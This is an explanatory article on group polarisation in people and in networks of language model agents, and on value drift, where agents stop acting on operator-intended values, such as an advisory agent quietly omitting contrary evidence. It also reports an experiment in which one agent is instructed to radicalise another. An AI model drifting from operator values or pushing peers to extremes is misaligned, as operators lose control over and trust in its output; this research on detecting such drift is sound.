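# Like-minded communities and value drift in language model agents

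## The basic ideas of group polarisation and value drift

Group polarisation is the tendency of people who already agree on an issue to hold a stronger version of their shared view after discussing it together. A group has polarised when its average view after discussion is further in the direction it already favoured. Social psychologists have studied the effect since the 1960s, and Brauer, Judd and Gliner (1995), in *The Effects of Repeated Expressions on Attitude Polarization During Group Discussions*, reported that more than 200 studies had found it.

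The same question now arises for language model agents. A language model agent is a language model run repeatedly with instructions, the ability to exchange messages or act, and often a memory. Developers deploy such agents in teams, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input, and on some shared platforms agents post and reply to one another. An agent in these settings may mostly read messages from agents that resemble it, such as copies of the same model, agents with the same assignment, or accounts it chose to follow. A like-minded cluster is a set of agents that hold similar views and mostly read one another's messages. Such clusters can form through homophily, the tendency of similar agents to link to or listen to one another.

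If clusters of agents polarise as groups of people do, an operator (the person or organisation that deploys an agent and sets its instructions) could start with agents that behave as intended and later find that they no longer do, even though nobody has changed their instructions. Researchers disagree about whether this happens. Like-minded agents may push one another towards more extreme positions. They may instead return to the position the underlying model tends towards, regardless of the views of the agents around them. Or each agent may adopt the view held by most of the agents it can see.

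### How an agent carries a view

A language model is made up of numerical weights that are set during training. In the studies of agent communities discussed here, the weights stay the same while the agents talk, and only the text that the model receives each time it runs changes. This text includes the prompt, which gives standing instructions and often a persona (a character, stance or background for the agent to adopt). It also includes the conversation so far and, in many systems, a memory of notes or summaries from earlier sessions. An agent "changes its mind" when something added to this text, such as a peer's argument or the agent's own earlier replies, makes a different answer more likely. Deleting the conversation and the memory returns the agent to its starting state.

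How firmly a persona fixes an agent's stance depends a good deal on how the persona is written. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had four agents play a game in which each credit contributed to a shared project returned 1.6 credits to the group but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. With no added instruction, the agents contributed something in about 85% of their decisions. Adding a sentence to each profile that told the agent to take the option that left it the most credits cut that figure by almost 79 percentage points. A milder sentence, about giving what one expects the others to give, raised it by 12 points when placed at the end of the profile but by only about 4 when placed near the beginning. A strongly worded persona can therefore almost determine what an agent does, though much is left to chance and to the model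 when the wording is mild.

A model has its own leaning, a position it tends towards when neither its persona nor its peers determine the answer. This leaning is the main reason why findings about people do not automatically carry over to agents. Strangers bring different histories to a discussion, but agents that run on one model all share its leaning, whatever personas the operator has given them.

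### What happened when like-minded people talked

Research on group polarisation began in 1961, when the psychologist Stoner asked people to advise an imaginary person choosing between a safe option and a riskier but more attractive one. After discussing the choice as a group, they gave riskier advice. For some years the effect seemed to be only a shift toward risk. In 1972, Myers and Arenson showed that discussion could also make a group more cautious if it had leaned toward caution at the start. In both cases, discussion moved the group further from the middle, toward the side it already preferred.

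By then Moscovici and Zavalloni had found the same pattern in political attitudes. In their 1969 experiments, French students rated statements individually on a scale from -3 to +3, discussed them in groups until they agreed on a rating, and then rated them individually again. *Group-Induced Extremization*, a 1973 paper by Lamm, Trommsdorff and Rost-Schaude, gives the averages. On statements about President de Gaulle, whom the students mildly favoured, the average rose from 0.90 to 1.18. On statements about Americans, whom they mildly disliked, it fell from -0.61 to -1.09. The shift persisted in the later individual ratings, so the students had not merely gone along with the group. Liu and colleagues have since repeated this procedure with language model agents.

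The two averages moved by 0.28 and 0.48 on a scale six points long, and both ended less than halfway from the midpoint to the end. In this literature, "more extreme" means further from the midpoint than before, which can still be quite moderate.

Lamm and colleagues point to three other studies that tested whether repeated questioning alone could explain a shift like the students'. These studies questioned some participants a second time with no discussion in between, and those participants' answers did not shift. Experiments on agents need the same check, called a no-discussion control, in which the experimenters question agents repeatedly but let them hear no peers. This shows how far the agents move on their own.

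An experiment that Myers and Bishop published in 1970 is closer to the case of like-minded clusters. They formed separate groups of more and less prejudiced participants and had each group discuss race relations, without asking them to reach agreement. On a scale from -9 to +9, where negative scores indicated prejudice, the more prejudiced groups went from -1.10 to -3.01 and the less prejudiced groups from 2.94 to 3.41. The gap between them grew from about 4 points to about 6.4, mostly because the more prejudiced groups became even more prejudiced.

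Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007), in *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, extended research on group polarisation beyond students. They placed 63 Colorado citizens in groups with others from their own city, either Boulder, which is mostly liberal, or Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. The groups discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. On all three issues, the Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, which widened the gap between the cities. Opinions within each group also became more alike. Both changes appeared in anonymous written responses, so they are hard to attribute to a show of loyalty in front of neighbours. The sample was small and came from one state, but the direction of the results agrees with a large body of earlier work.

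### Why discussion moves people outward

Psychologists have two main explanations for group polarisation, the first of which concerns persuasive arguments. Each person knows only some of the possible arguments for and against a position, and these largely determine their initial view. In discussion, people mostly give arguments for the side they favour, so members of a like-minded group hear some new reasons for their own side and few against it, and their views become more extreme. Myers and Bishop counted the arguments in a 1971 experiment and found that 76% favoured the initially dominant side. Brauer and colleagues note that opinions also shifted when other experimenters gave people new arguments without telling them where anyone else stood.

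The social comparison explanation is that most people like to think they are somewhat better than average by their group's standards, and when the group leans one way on a question, being better means leaning further that way. Before a discussion, members tend to underestimate how far the others lean. A member who had felt like a rather committed supporter learns during the discussion that they are an ordinary one, and takes a stronger position to stand out again. Since the others do the same, the group's average moves too. The psychologist Roger Brown described the motive as wanting to differ from the mean "in the right direction and to the right degree". There is also direct evidence for this explanation, since simply showing people how others had answered, without any discussion, was enough to produce a shift.

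*The Law of Group Polarization* (Sunstein, 1999) brought the subject to lawyers and political theorists. It makes a related distinction between informational influence, where other people's behaviour is evidence about what is true or sensible, and reputational influence, where it is evidence about what they will think of you. A language model can plainly respond to an argument in its text, but it is much less clear whether it has anything like a concern for its standing or only imitates the writing of people who do.

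Psychologists have disagreed about whether persuasive arguments or social comparison explains polarisation in people. Sanders and Baron held that comparison motivates people to shift their views and that arguments make the shift easier. *Persuasive argumentation and social comparison as determinants of attitude polarization*, a reply to their criticism, argues that comparison is neither necessary nor sufficient and that arguments alone are enough. One way to test this is to put two opposed subgroups into one discussion. The gap between them should widen if members mainly want to outdo their own side, but shrink if they mainly respond to new arguments, because each side now hears the other's. In *Depolarization of attitudes in groups*, which tested this with 455 undergraduates, the gap shrank greatly. Some ordinary polarisation also occurred, but it was comparatively small. The result favours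 the argument explanation without ruling out the other, and in 1995 Brauer and colleagues regarded both as well supported.

Both explanations leave out the possibility that people's views shift because they state them repeatedly during a discussion. To separate this effect from that of listening to others, Brauer and colleagues had 140 students in groups of four meet in pairs for one-minute exchanges on issues where the group generally agreed. A fixed schedule decided who spoke about what, so that how often a student stated a view on an issue (up to six times) was almost unrelated to how often that student heard others' views on it (up to five). Students who had stated a view more often ended up more extreme on it. The effect was stronger in groups whose members used one another's arguments as their own.

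Speaking repeatedly shifted people's views, but answering a second questionnaire without discussion did not. An agent is also exposed to its own statements, because its earlier replies usually stay in the text it receives next. A control that only asks an agent for its opinion again may therefore be too weak. A better control would have the agent write out its case as many times as it would in a real exchange.

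Group identity also has an influence, since people who see their group as having a rival may move towards whatever sets their group apart. In a 1969 study by Doise, students discussed their own school, and some of them also had to estimate what students at a rival school thought of them. The groups with the rival in mind shifted more, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance and did not hold up in the students' later individual answers.

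### Mixed groups and deliberative polls

Discussion does not always make groups more extreme, despite the title of Sunstein's paper, "The Law of Group Polarization". The best counter-evidence comes from deliberative polls. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, give the participants balanced briefing material, have them discuss it in small moderated groups and question experts who disagree, and then survey them again. Sunstein noted that these groups do not polarise systematically, and attributed this to the setting, in which the organisers rather than the participants supply much of the argument.

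*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports one such poll, called America in One Room. In September 2019, a sample of 526 American voters spent a long weekend in Dallas in groups of about 13, while a control group of 844 answered the same questions at home. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The two parties started far apart on 26 of these, with many members of each at opposite ends of the scale. After the weekend, the parties were closer on 22 of the 26, and the change was statistically significant on 19, according to Stanford News (2021).

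The proposal to admit fewer refugees shows what could produce such a figure. Average Republican support fell from 7.05 to 4.72, crossing the midpoint. Democrats, already opposed, went from 3.30 to 2.39. The Democrats moved further from the midpoint, as a polarising group would, but the gap between the parties narrowed from 3.75 points to 2.33 because the Republicans moved further in the same direction. On a few proposals the gap did not narrow. On the Green New Deal, a plan for large public investment in renewable energy and infrastructure, it widened from 4.59 to 4.98.

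Fishkin and colleagues designed the event to weaken both of the main mechanisms. The briefings and moderators put arguments from each side in front of every group, which corrects the imbalance in the arguments people hear. Nobody had to vote or declare a final position publicly, which removes much of the pressure to keep up with the others. The organisers changed all these things at once, along with the make-up of the groups, so we cannot tell from the experiment which change mattered most. People in the Colorado experiment also answered anonymously and still polarised, so privacy alone probably does not prevent polarisation. Balanced information alone does not seem to reduce it either, because in earlier deliberative polls people who received only the information changed their minds little or not at all.

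Discussing the same proposals with a well-informed partner does not seem to be enough to bring the parties closer either. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), some 4,000 Americans talked with chatbots about 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls. The gap between the parties had shrunk by 0.31 points on average in the original polls, but it was essentially unchanged after the chats. The comparison suggests that being among people who disagree helps narrow the gap, though the study tested people talking to models one at a time, not models talking to one another.

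### Four outcomes to keep apart

Studies of agents may use "shifted" or "polarised" to describe quite different outcomes. Suppose six agents rate a proposal from -3 (strongly against) to +3 (strongly for). Their average rating starts at +1, while the model they run on tends to answer -1 when asked without a persona. The table gives four ways their discussion might end.

| | The six ratings | Average | Highest minus lowest |
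|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | -1, 0, +1, +1, +2, +3 | +1 | 4 |
| Group polarisation | +1, +2, +2, +2, +2, +3 | +2 | 2 |
| Convergence on the group's average | +1, +1, +1, +1, +1, +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Division into camps | -1, -1, +2, +2, +2, +2 | +1 | 3 |
| Common shift towards the model's own leaning | -2, -1, -1, -1, -1, 0 | -1 | 2 |

In group polarisation, a group's average view becomes more extreme in the direction it already favoured. In convergence, the average stays the same and the members come to agree. In division into camps, a population splits into groups with opposed views, whether or not those views become more extreme. In the example, the average stays the same and the most extreme agent moves from +3 to +2, but no agents remain in the middle. People usually mean this kind of division when they speak of "a polarised society", and using "polarisation" for both division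 and group polarisation causes much confusion.

*Differentiation without Distancing. Explaining Bi-Polarization of Opinions without Negative Influence* examines how opposed groups can arise even if nobody shifts their opinion away from those they disagree with. Its experimenters gave each of eight participants three arguments about whether to build a leisure centre in town A, in town B or somewhere between, so that they controlled which arguments each person knew at the start. Persuasive arguments and homophily are enough to explain how a split could arise. If people who lean towards A exchange arguments mostly with one another, and people who lean towards B do the same, each side gathers more arguments for its own position and the two sides move further apart.

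A shift towards the model's own leaning is easy to recognise in the table only because that leaning is on the other side of zero. If the leaning were +2, the agents would move from +1 to +2 whether or not they influenced one another, and the result would look like group polarisation. The no-discussion control helps distinguish the two, because if agents that don't hear from others also drift to +2, the discussion has added nothing. It also helps to run a second group that starts at -1. This group should move to about -2 if its members push one another outward, but towards +2 if the model's leaning is causing the shift.

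Conformity, an agent's tendency to adopt the view that most visible peers hold, can also look like polarisation. If, among the six starting ratings, only the two agents at -1 and 0 change their views, both moving to +1, the average rises to +1.5. By definition the group has polarised, although the four agents that were in favour from the start have not moved. Lamm and colleagues thought that much of the polarisation found in human groups came from a minority joining the majority. They could point to one body of data in which the group averages had become more extreme while the individual members, on the whole, had not. But even they did not think this explained everything, since Myers and Bishop had found individuals becoming more extreme as well. A study that reports only the group average therefore leaves open whether its agents became more extreme or a minority joined the majority.

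### When a change of opinion is value drift

An operator's intended values are the priorities and limits that the operator wants an agent to act on. Value drift is a lasting movement of the agent's expressed or enacted values away from those intended values. Group polarisation differs because its definition requires neither a lasting movement nor a comparison with intended values.

Suppose a city uses a team of agents to prepare advice on transport. It wants them to report evidence on both sides, admit uncertainty and stay within a budget. One agent rates a congestion charge at +1, then raises its rating to +2 after a colleague produces a sound traffic study. The agent's opinion has changed, but it has done what the city wanted, so there is no drift. If instead the rating stays at +1 but the agent, after weeks among enthusiasts, stops mentioning studies that found no benefit, it has drifted,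 even though a questionnaire about the charge would show no change. The agent might still say, if asked, that balanced reporting is important, which is why the definition covers enacted values as well as expressed ones.

An agent can also drift by becoming more moderate. If the city gives one agent the persona of a sceptic to look for flaws in each plan, and that agent moves to its team's average view or back to the model's own leaning, the result is calmer and more agreeable, but the city no longer has a sceptic. Conversely, agents that the city wants to be careful with money might persuade one another to be even more careful, and up to some point that would be polarisation in the direction the operator intended.

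An agent that echoes its peers during a discussion but answers as before in the next session has conformed temporarily, without a lasting change in its values. Because the weights stay the same, a change can outlive the conversation only if something carries it over, typically a note in memory or a post that the agent or its peers will read again. Researchers can check for a lasting change by questioning the agent later and in private, as Moscovici and Zavalloni did with their students after the group had reached its verdict. The length of the delay may matter too. The moderating effect of America in One Room showed up in confidential questionnaires at the end of the weekend, but the educational site PolicyEd's (2022) discussion questions on the experiment include why people "ultimately went back to their old views".

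## The view that like-minded agents push one another to extremes

Language model agents that agree with one another could become more extreme in much the same way people do. Each agent mostly reads arguments for the side it already favours, so it takes a slightly stronger position and writes a slightly stronger message for the others to read. The evidence comes mainly from simulations in which researchers give agents opinions on a contested question and control or record whom each agent hears.

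### Ohagi's echo chambers

*Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers* (Ohagi, 2024) describes an early simulation of this kind, with groups of 100 agents running on June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The agents discussed either whether AI should have human rights or whether students with a master's degree should go on to a doctorate or find a job. Each agent received a name, a stance on a five-step scale and a reason of about 50 words for holding it. On AI rights, the scale ran from -2 ("absolutely must give") to +2 ("absolutely must not give"), and 20 agents started at each step. In each of ten turns, every agent read the stances and reasons of five others, and the model then generated a new stance and reason to replace the agent's own.

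Ohagi built the echo chamber into the choice of those five. For an agent with a stance s above zero, a possible partner with stance t had a weight of 1 / (1 + e^(-α(t - s))), and agents below zero followed the mirror image of this rule. The number α sets the strength of the echo chamber. At zero, every partner has the same weight. For an agent at +1, the two main settings give these weights:

| Partner's stance | +2 | +1 | 0 | -1 | -2 |
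|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker echo chamber (α = 0.5) | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Stronger echo chamber (α = 1) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.05 |

The rule in Ohagi's echo chamber makes an agent more likely to hear a given partner who is more extreme on its own side than one who agrees with it exactly. This differs from a room of like-minded people, who hear whoever is there.

In the stronger echo chamber, GPT-4 agents discussing AI rights in English split between the two ends of the scale. On average over three runs, 55 of the 100 agents chose "absolutely must not give" and 45 chose "absolutely must give". GPT-3.5 agents also split, but almost all of them took moderate positions, with about 69 at "better not to give" and 31 at "better to give". In the weaker echo chamber, both models' agents united against giving AI rights. All the GPT-3.5 agents settled on "better not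 to give", and 99 of the 100 GPT-4 agents settled on "absolutely must not give".

The GPT-4 agents split into camps, and each camp also became more extreme. Agents that started on either side of the midpoint were on average 1.5 steps from it, and all agents finished 2 steps from it. But the GPT-4 agents in the weaker echo chamber, which heard a broad mix of views, also moved to the end of the scale, and Ohagi found no significant difference when α was set to zero. On this topic, separation seems to have determined whether GPT-4 agents ended at one extreme or two, but not to have made them extreme.

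Results on the other topic, the doctorate, were less consistent. GPT-4 agents discussing it in English split towards the two extremes in both echo chambers, but in Japanese discussions all 100 agents finished neutral, whichever model and setting Ohagi used.

Changing the starting distribution gave better evidence that peers were moving the agents. Ohagi put 60 agents at "better to give" and 10 at each of the other four stances. In the weaker echo chamber, the group unified on "absolutely must give", and its average moved from half a step in favour of AI rights to the full two steps. This is group polarisation. The model's own leaning cannot explain it, because the same model had unified on the opposite end from an even start. In the stronger echo chamber, nearly 80% of the agents ended at "absolutely must give" and the rest at the opposite end.

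Ohagi found that groups of 25 and 50 behaved like groups of 100, but groups of 10 unified in every setting. Each agent in a group of 10 hears five of the nine others, so hardly any rule for choosing partners could keep it from hearing the other side.

Agents given a persona that called them stubborn and always sure of being right finished with almost exactly the stances they had started with. A persona that made agents easily swayed changed how they updated, but their final stances were similar to those of ordinary agents. Ohagi measured the updating by fitting each agent's new stance to its old one and to the average stance of the partners it had heard. For ordinary GPT-4 agents, the weights were 0.72 on the old stance and 0.53 on the partners' average. They were 1.00 and 0.01 for stubborn agents, and 0.20 and 0.90 for easily swayed agents.

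Ohagi attributes the splits to these models' ability to take both their own stance and other agents' stances into account, so an agent that mostly hears more extreme partners becomes more extreme itself. GPT-3.5 agents working in Japanese gave almost all the weight to their partners' stances, and they always converged on one stance. The easily swayed GPT-4 agents are a problem for this explanation because they deferred to their partners about as much as the GPT-3.5 agents did but still ended up with much the same distribution of stances as ordinary agents.

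In the weaker echo chamber, agents that exchanged reasons had unified. When Ohagi removed the reasons and let agents see only stances, two of the three runs split towards the extremes and one unified. With reasons present, agents tended to combine several arguments into a single summary, which seems to have helped them agree. Three runs are very few, but they suggest that agents can divide without exchanging any arguments, which the persuasive arguments explanation of polarisation in people would not predict.

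### Networks in which agents choose their contacts

Unlike Ohagi's agents, those in *Emergence of polarization in networks of large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) had some choice over whom they heard. The simulation was also larger, with 1,000 agents in each main network. Every network discussed one American political issue: which party to support, gun control, or a ban on abortion. An agent had no background or personality, only an opinion on a five-level scale of left, moderate left, neutral, moderate right and right. At the start, 40% were neutral, 20% were at each moderate position and 10% were at each end. The main runs used GPT-3.5, and Piao and colleagues repeated the simulation with GPT-4o, ChatGLM, Llama-3 and DeepSeek-V3.

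In each round, an agent first wrote a short message supporting its current opinion. It then saw the opinion and supporting message of another agent it was already linked to and decided whether to keep talking to that agent. If it declined, the program assigned it a random stranger. The agent then wrote a message to persuade its partner, read the messages it had received, and chose one of the five positions again, giving a new reason.

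The share of neutral opinions fell from 40% to 22.5% on party support, 5.1% on abortion and 0.4% on gun control, and the agents that were no longer neutral formed a left-leaning and a right-leaning camp. The share of interactions between members of the same camp rose several-fold, to between 48.5% and 88.3% depending on the issue. Nobody had told the agents to prefer their own side, but an agent deciding whether to keep a contact knew only that contact's opinion and argument on the issue, so it had little else to base a preference on. People, by contrast, have many other reasons to keep friends they disagree with.

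In the preprint *Emergence of human-like polarization among large language model agents* (Piao, Lu and colleagues, 2025), the division into two camps depended on this sorting. When the researchers made agents talk to random partners throughout, or only to the contacts they began with, one side came to dominate, with about 75% of the agents. When they lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's outputs are, agents changed contacts less than half as often and the network became less polarised.

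#### How far individual agents moved

Piao and colleagues measured a network's polarisation as the average distance of its agents from neutral, which ranges from 0 if every agent is neutral to 2 if every agent is at one end of the scale or the other. The starting distribution scores 0.8. A thousand agents who all strongly favour the left would score 2, and so would two opposed camps of 500, so the score measures how extreme the agents are but not how divided they are.

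They also tracked whether each agent became more extreme on its own side from one round to the next. Agents with same-camp contacts more radical than themselves did so by an average of about 0.7 of a step on party support, 0.5 on abortion and 0.2 on gun control. This is valuable because it shows changes in individuals, not just in the group average.

Still, an agent that moves towards more radical contacts may only be catching up with them or conforming. Catching up can bring a cluster as far as its most extreme members but no further.

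In another run, Piao and colleagues started a network with 80% of the agents neutral, 10% at each moderate position and none at either extreme. Most agents could see mainly neutral contacts, but the network still divided into two opposed communities after a longer time. This result is harder to explain by conformity, because agents that simply copied the majority should have settled on neutrality.

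#### The model's own leaning

In the original runs, the left-leaning camp was consistently larger. To find out why, Piao and colleagues paired agents that held the same opinion and let one try to persuade the other of it. After one exchange, right-leaning agents occasionally switched to the left, but left-leaning agents never switched to the right. Some agents assigned to the right even wrote messages praising the Democrats. The direction of the tilt varied by model, and networks of Llama-3 agents tilted to the right.

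Piao and colleagues then had each agent check, after writing a message or changing its opinion, whether the result was consistent with its position, and try again if not. With this check, the two camps ended up roughly equal. They conclude that the polarisation comes from interaction rather than from the model's bias.

A one-sided leaning would have trouble producing two balanced camps, but the check may have helped keep the camps apart. The prompt printed in the preprint restates an agent's old and new opinions and has the agent judge whether the change is "plausible and valid". An agent that keeps failing the check sits out that step and keeps its old opinion, which makes it harder for agents to cross to the other side, whatever their contacts say. Agents also divided without the check, so it cannot be the only cause of the split, but the balanced result is weaker evidence against the model's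 leaning than it first seems.

#### Instructed bias and influential accounts

Two habits could drive the process in people. Selective exposure is a preference for hearing those who agree with you, and confirmation bias is a tendency to read new information as support for what you already think. Piao and colleagues tested them in networks of 100 agents by varying how many were told to behave in one of these ways. The network became more polarised as more agents were given the instruction.

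This shows that the habits are enough to increase polarisation among agents. Evidence on whether agents have these habits without instruction comes instead from the sorting described above and from the agents' own explanations, some of which show the same pattern. Agents that became more polarised also accumulated more arguments for their side, as the persuasive arguments explanation predicts.

Influential accounts that sent messages to everyone also affected polarisation. They increased it when they took sides, in equal numbers on the left and right, and reduced it by 28.5% when they were neutral.

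Agents met opponents in only about 7% to 10% of interactions, and these meetings did not reliably moderate their views. Some agents became more extreme afterwards, though in the preprint only 0.8% to 2.1% did.

### Trying to reverse the division

If like-minded company keeps agents extreme, breaking it up should make them more moderate. Piao and colleagues tried five interventions on a network that had already divided over party support, with a polarisation level of about 1.3. Each ran from round 35 to round 40. The table gives the 95% confidence intervals for the reductions in polarisation.

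| Intervention | Fall in polarisation level (scale of 0 to 2) | Fall in same-camp interactions (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents talk to random partners | 0.01 to 0.06 | 19 to 20 |
| Agents receive messages only from moderate opponents | 0.01 to 0.03 | 48 |
| Prompts tell agents to seek varied partners | 0.00 to 0.01 | 1 to 2 |
| Prompts tell agents to be open to persuasion | 0.12 to 0.18 | 2 to 4 |
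| Influential accounts send everyone neutral messages | 0.05 to 0.18 | 2 to 6 |

The intervals reflect variation between successive rounds, not between repeated runs, so they probably understate the uncertainty. The differences between interventions are still large. Polarisation fell by about 2% when agents received messages only from moderate opponents, which eliminated same-camp interactions. It fell by 11.8% when agents were told to be open-minded, which barely changed whom they talked to, and by 8.8% with neutral influential accounts.

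So the like-minded contacts that helped to form the camps apparently did not keep them in place, at least over a few rounds. An agent's prompt includes its own opinion and its latest reason for it each time, and these may be enough to keep the opinion from changing. The instruction to seek varied partners failed because agents had largely stopped changing contacts by round 35, and those with the instruction kept the like-minded contacts they had.

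Open-mindedness and contact with opponents reduced polarisation more together than separately. In a separate test on abortion, Piao and colleagues gave agents a made-up study that linked open-mindedness to success in life and asked them to explain the link. On its own, this reduced polarisation by about 1%, which was not statistically significant. Among agents that heard only opponents, those also given the made-up study moderated significantly more than those that were not.

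The general pattern has some independent support. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) includes a rerun of a different echo chamber simulation, by Wang and colleagues, in which agents see the views of neighbours with similar beliefs. Averaged over five runs, the agents' beliefs again became more spread out across the network while neighbours grew more alike. This is good evidence that the agents divided into camps, but a wider spread does not show whether each cluster moved beyond the views it started with.

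### Reinforcing a belief the agent already holds

Many agents change at once in the network simulations, so it is difficult to see what a single supportive partner does. In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) used only two agents, a target and an influencer. The target played a person whose age, religion, politics and other traits came from a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. The influencer was told to make the target's beliefs more extreme. The researchers ran the experiment with 3,309 personas, using Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

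Before the conversation, the influencer identified a belief that mattered to the target, and the target picked one it considered unimportant. In one condition the influencer reinforced the important belief, and in the other it promoted the unimportant one. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns of a 30-turn conversation, the researchers asked the target how important the belief was, how it felt about supporters and opponents, how much money and time it would give, and whether it would accept violence for the cause. They kept these questions and answers out of the conversation so that the target could not build on them later.

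Both kinds of influence made targets more extreme on every measure. Reinforcing an important belief had the larger effect on all of them, even after the researchers subtracted the change in the matching controls. Most of the increase came early, and the answers then levelled off or sometimes fell slightly. Two other open models gave qualitatively similar results.

Neutral discussion of an important belief left the target's answers fairly flat, so neither discussion nor repeated questioning alone strengthened the belief. When the influencer reinforced one belief, the target's answers on a related belief also rose, while its answers on the unimportant belief stayed comparatively low and stable. If the target had merely started giving higher numbers, its answers on all the beliefs would have risen.

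Of these experiments, Seckin and colleagues' comes closest to showing that agreement strengthens an agent's position. It resembles a like-minded cluster less closely, because the influencer was trying to radicalise its target and never changed its own mind. Members of a cluster influence one another, and none of them need be trying to make the others more extreme. Seckin and colleagues also leave open whether targets would keep their new positions when challenged.

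### The argument in premises

Put together, the case for the view runs as follows.

1. An agent in a like-minded cluster mostly reads messages that support the side it already favours.
2. Reading such messages tends to make the agent's next position stronger.
3. The cluster lasts, either because agents prefer contacts who agree with them or because the operator keeps them together.
4. Nothing else, such as the model's own leaning, pulls agents back as strongly as their peers push them outward.

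It follows that a like-minded cluster will move further in the direction it already favours, and that two opposed clusters will move apart.

Agents in like-minded clusters read supportive messages almost by definition. There is also fairly good evidence that the clusters persist. Agents in Piao and colleagues' networks sorted themselves and then mostly kept their contacts, and agents don't need to sort themselves if an operator assigns them to separate teams.

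The claim that supportive messages strengthen a position has more support than one might expect, but all of it comes from conditions that rather favour the claim. Seckin and colleagues used a partner instructed to radicalise. Ohagi used a rule that made agents more likely to hear from someone more extreme, and Piao and colleagues asked agents to write persuasive messages. A stricter test would give agents partners who, on average, hold the same view as strongly as they do, and would ask them only to discuss it.

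Whether peers outweigh other influences depends on the topic and the model. Japanese-language agents in Ohagi's experiment all became neutral about the doctorate, even in the stronger echo chamber. When Piao and colleagues had agents discuss whether the Earth is flat, all of them came to strongly oppose the idea within ten rounds. The view is therefore most plausible for questions on which the model has no firm answer of its own or already leans the same way as the cluster.

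### The objection that agents are playing partisans

Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about how Americans divide over guns and abortion. An agent told to argue for one political side might become more partisan because people in such writing usually do. The simulation would then reproduce a pattern from that writing, and the agents' influence on one another would explain much less of their move toward extremes.

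The prompts give this objection some force. Piao and colleagues told each agent to assume it was someone who cares about the issue, and to write a tweet to persuade itself of its assigned opinion. When the agent updated its opinion, they asked whether it had "been persuaded to decide your tendency", which does little to encourage neutrality. The flat Earth result also fits the objection, because agents divided on topics that famously divide people and agreed on one where nearly everyone agrees. Piao and colleagues rightly read this as evidence that their system does not produce polarisation automatically, but a model following a learned script would produce the same result.

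The problem is common in this field. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations with language models, found that 50.6% of prompts imposed constraints that predetermined the outcome. The auditors also asked six recent models to identify each simulation's purpose from its instructions, and the models were right in 65.2% of cases. Among simulations of polarisation and echo chambers that were described in enough detail to judge, slightly more than half had prompts that steered the agents too much. In slightly more than half, at least three of the six models identified the purpose. When the auditors repeated five experiments of various kinds under stricter conditions, the reported effects often disappeared or reversed.

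According to *Agent-based Modeling* (2026), Chuang and colleagues found in 2024 that networks of language model agents drifted towards consensus unless the researchers induced confirmation bias.

However, a model that can name the purpose of an experiment when asked may not be acting on that knowledge during it. A script present in every condition also cannot by itself explain a difference between conditions. Ohagi used the same prompt in the weaker and stronger echo chambers and changed only the choice of partners. There is also no obvious human script that would lead GPT-4 agents to unite against AI rights when they start evenly split, but in favour of them when 60% already lean that way. The objection does little to weaken these comparisons, or Piao and colleagues' finding that chosen contacts produce two balanced camps and random contacts do not.

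It is a stronger objection to results that depend on how partisan the prompts are. The tests of selective exposure and confirmation bias mostly show that agents follow instructions to be biased, and the open-mindedness prompt may have worked because agents follow that instruction too. The disappearance of neutral agents is also suspect, because the prompts push agents to take sides.

Seckin and colleagues' results are mixed on this point. Their controls used the same personas, so role-play alone cannot explain the difference that reinforcement made. But the answers about money, hours and violence describe what a fictional person would do. Some targets replied that they were a neutral AI with no feelings, time or money to spend. Removing those replies did not change the main result, but a differently worded question about going to war did produce different answers. These measures show how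 far an agent will go in playing a character, but they are much weaker evidence of what the same agent would do with an operator's budget.

That distinction will not matter much to some operators. A company that runs agents as political characters on a public platform has to deal with whatever they post, even if the agents are only acting. The distinction matters more for agents that review code or plan deliveries, because their prompts are much less likely to evoke a story about partisans. The journal version of Piao and colleagues' paper is more careful on this point than the preprint. It drops "human-like" from the title and treats the results of the interventions as hypotheses that need testing with people.

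## The view that agents return to the model's own leanings

A persona is usually a few sentences of text given to a model that already has tendencies from its training. On the rival view, those sentences only weakly fix an agent's position, and as the agent talks, its answers drift towards the ones the model would give with no persona. Peers who agree with the agent don't prevent this, because they run on the same model and drift the same way. A like-minded cluster would then end up wherever the model leans, which could be a milder version of its starting view or the opposite one.

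*Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (2026) questions the assumption in many simulations of opinion change that the prompt controls the agent, so that one model could replace another without affecting the result. Experiments going back to 2023 also give good reason to doubt this assumption.

### Party members who became more moderate

In *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024) had a model write background stories for 40 Republican and 40 Democratic agents. The stories covered gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. Before each debate and after every round, the researchers asked the agents to rate how serious the problem was from 0 to 10, and kept these questions out of the conversation. They ran each debate 40 times with different agents. The main results come from a version of GPT-3.5,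 and two small open models behaved similarly.

To find the model's own leaning, the researchers added an agent whose only instruction was "You are an American". When this agent debated a Republican and a Democrat, its ratings stayed about the same and the other two agents' ratings moved towards them. It leaned towards the Democratic view on every topic except illegal immigration, so the Republican agents changed the most. Most of the change came in the first round. The partisan agents moved the same way when the researchers left this agent out, so its arguments cannot have been the cause.

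Taubenfeld and colleagues then had Republican agents talk to each other. The agents became more moderate and moved towards the rating of the party-less agent, whether or not it took part. Democratic agents showed a similar pattern when they talked to each other. The researchers contrast this with an experiment by Hobolt and colleagues in England, in which Labour and Conservative supporters became more polarised after discussing government policy with their own side.

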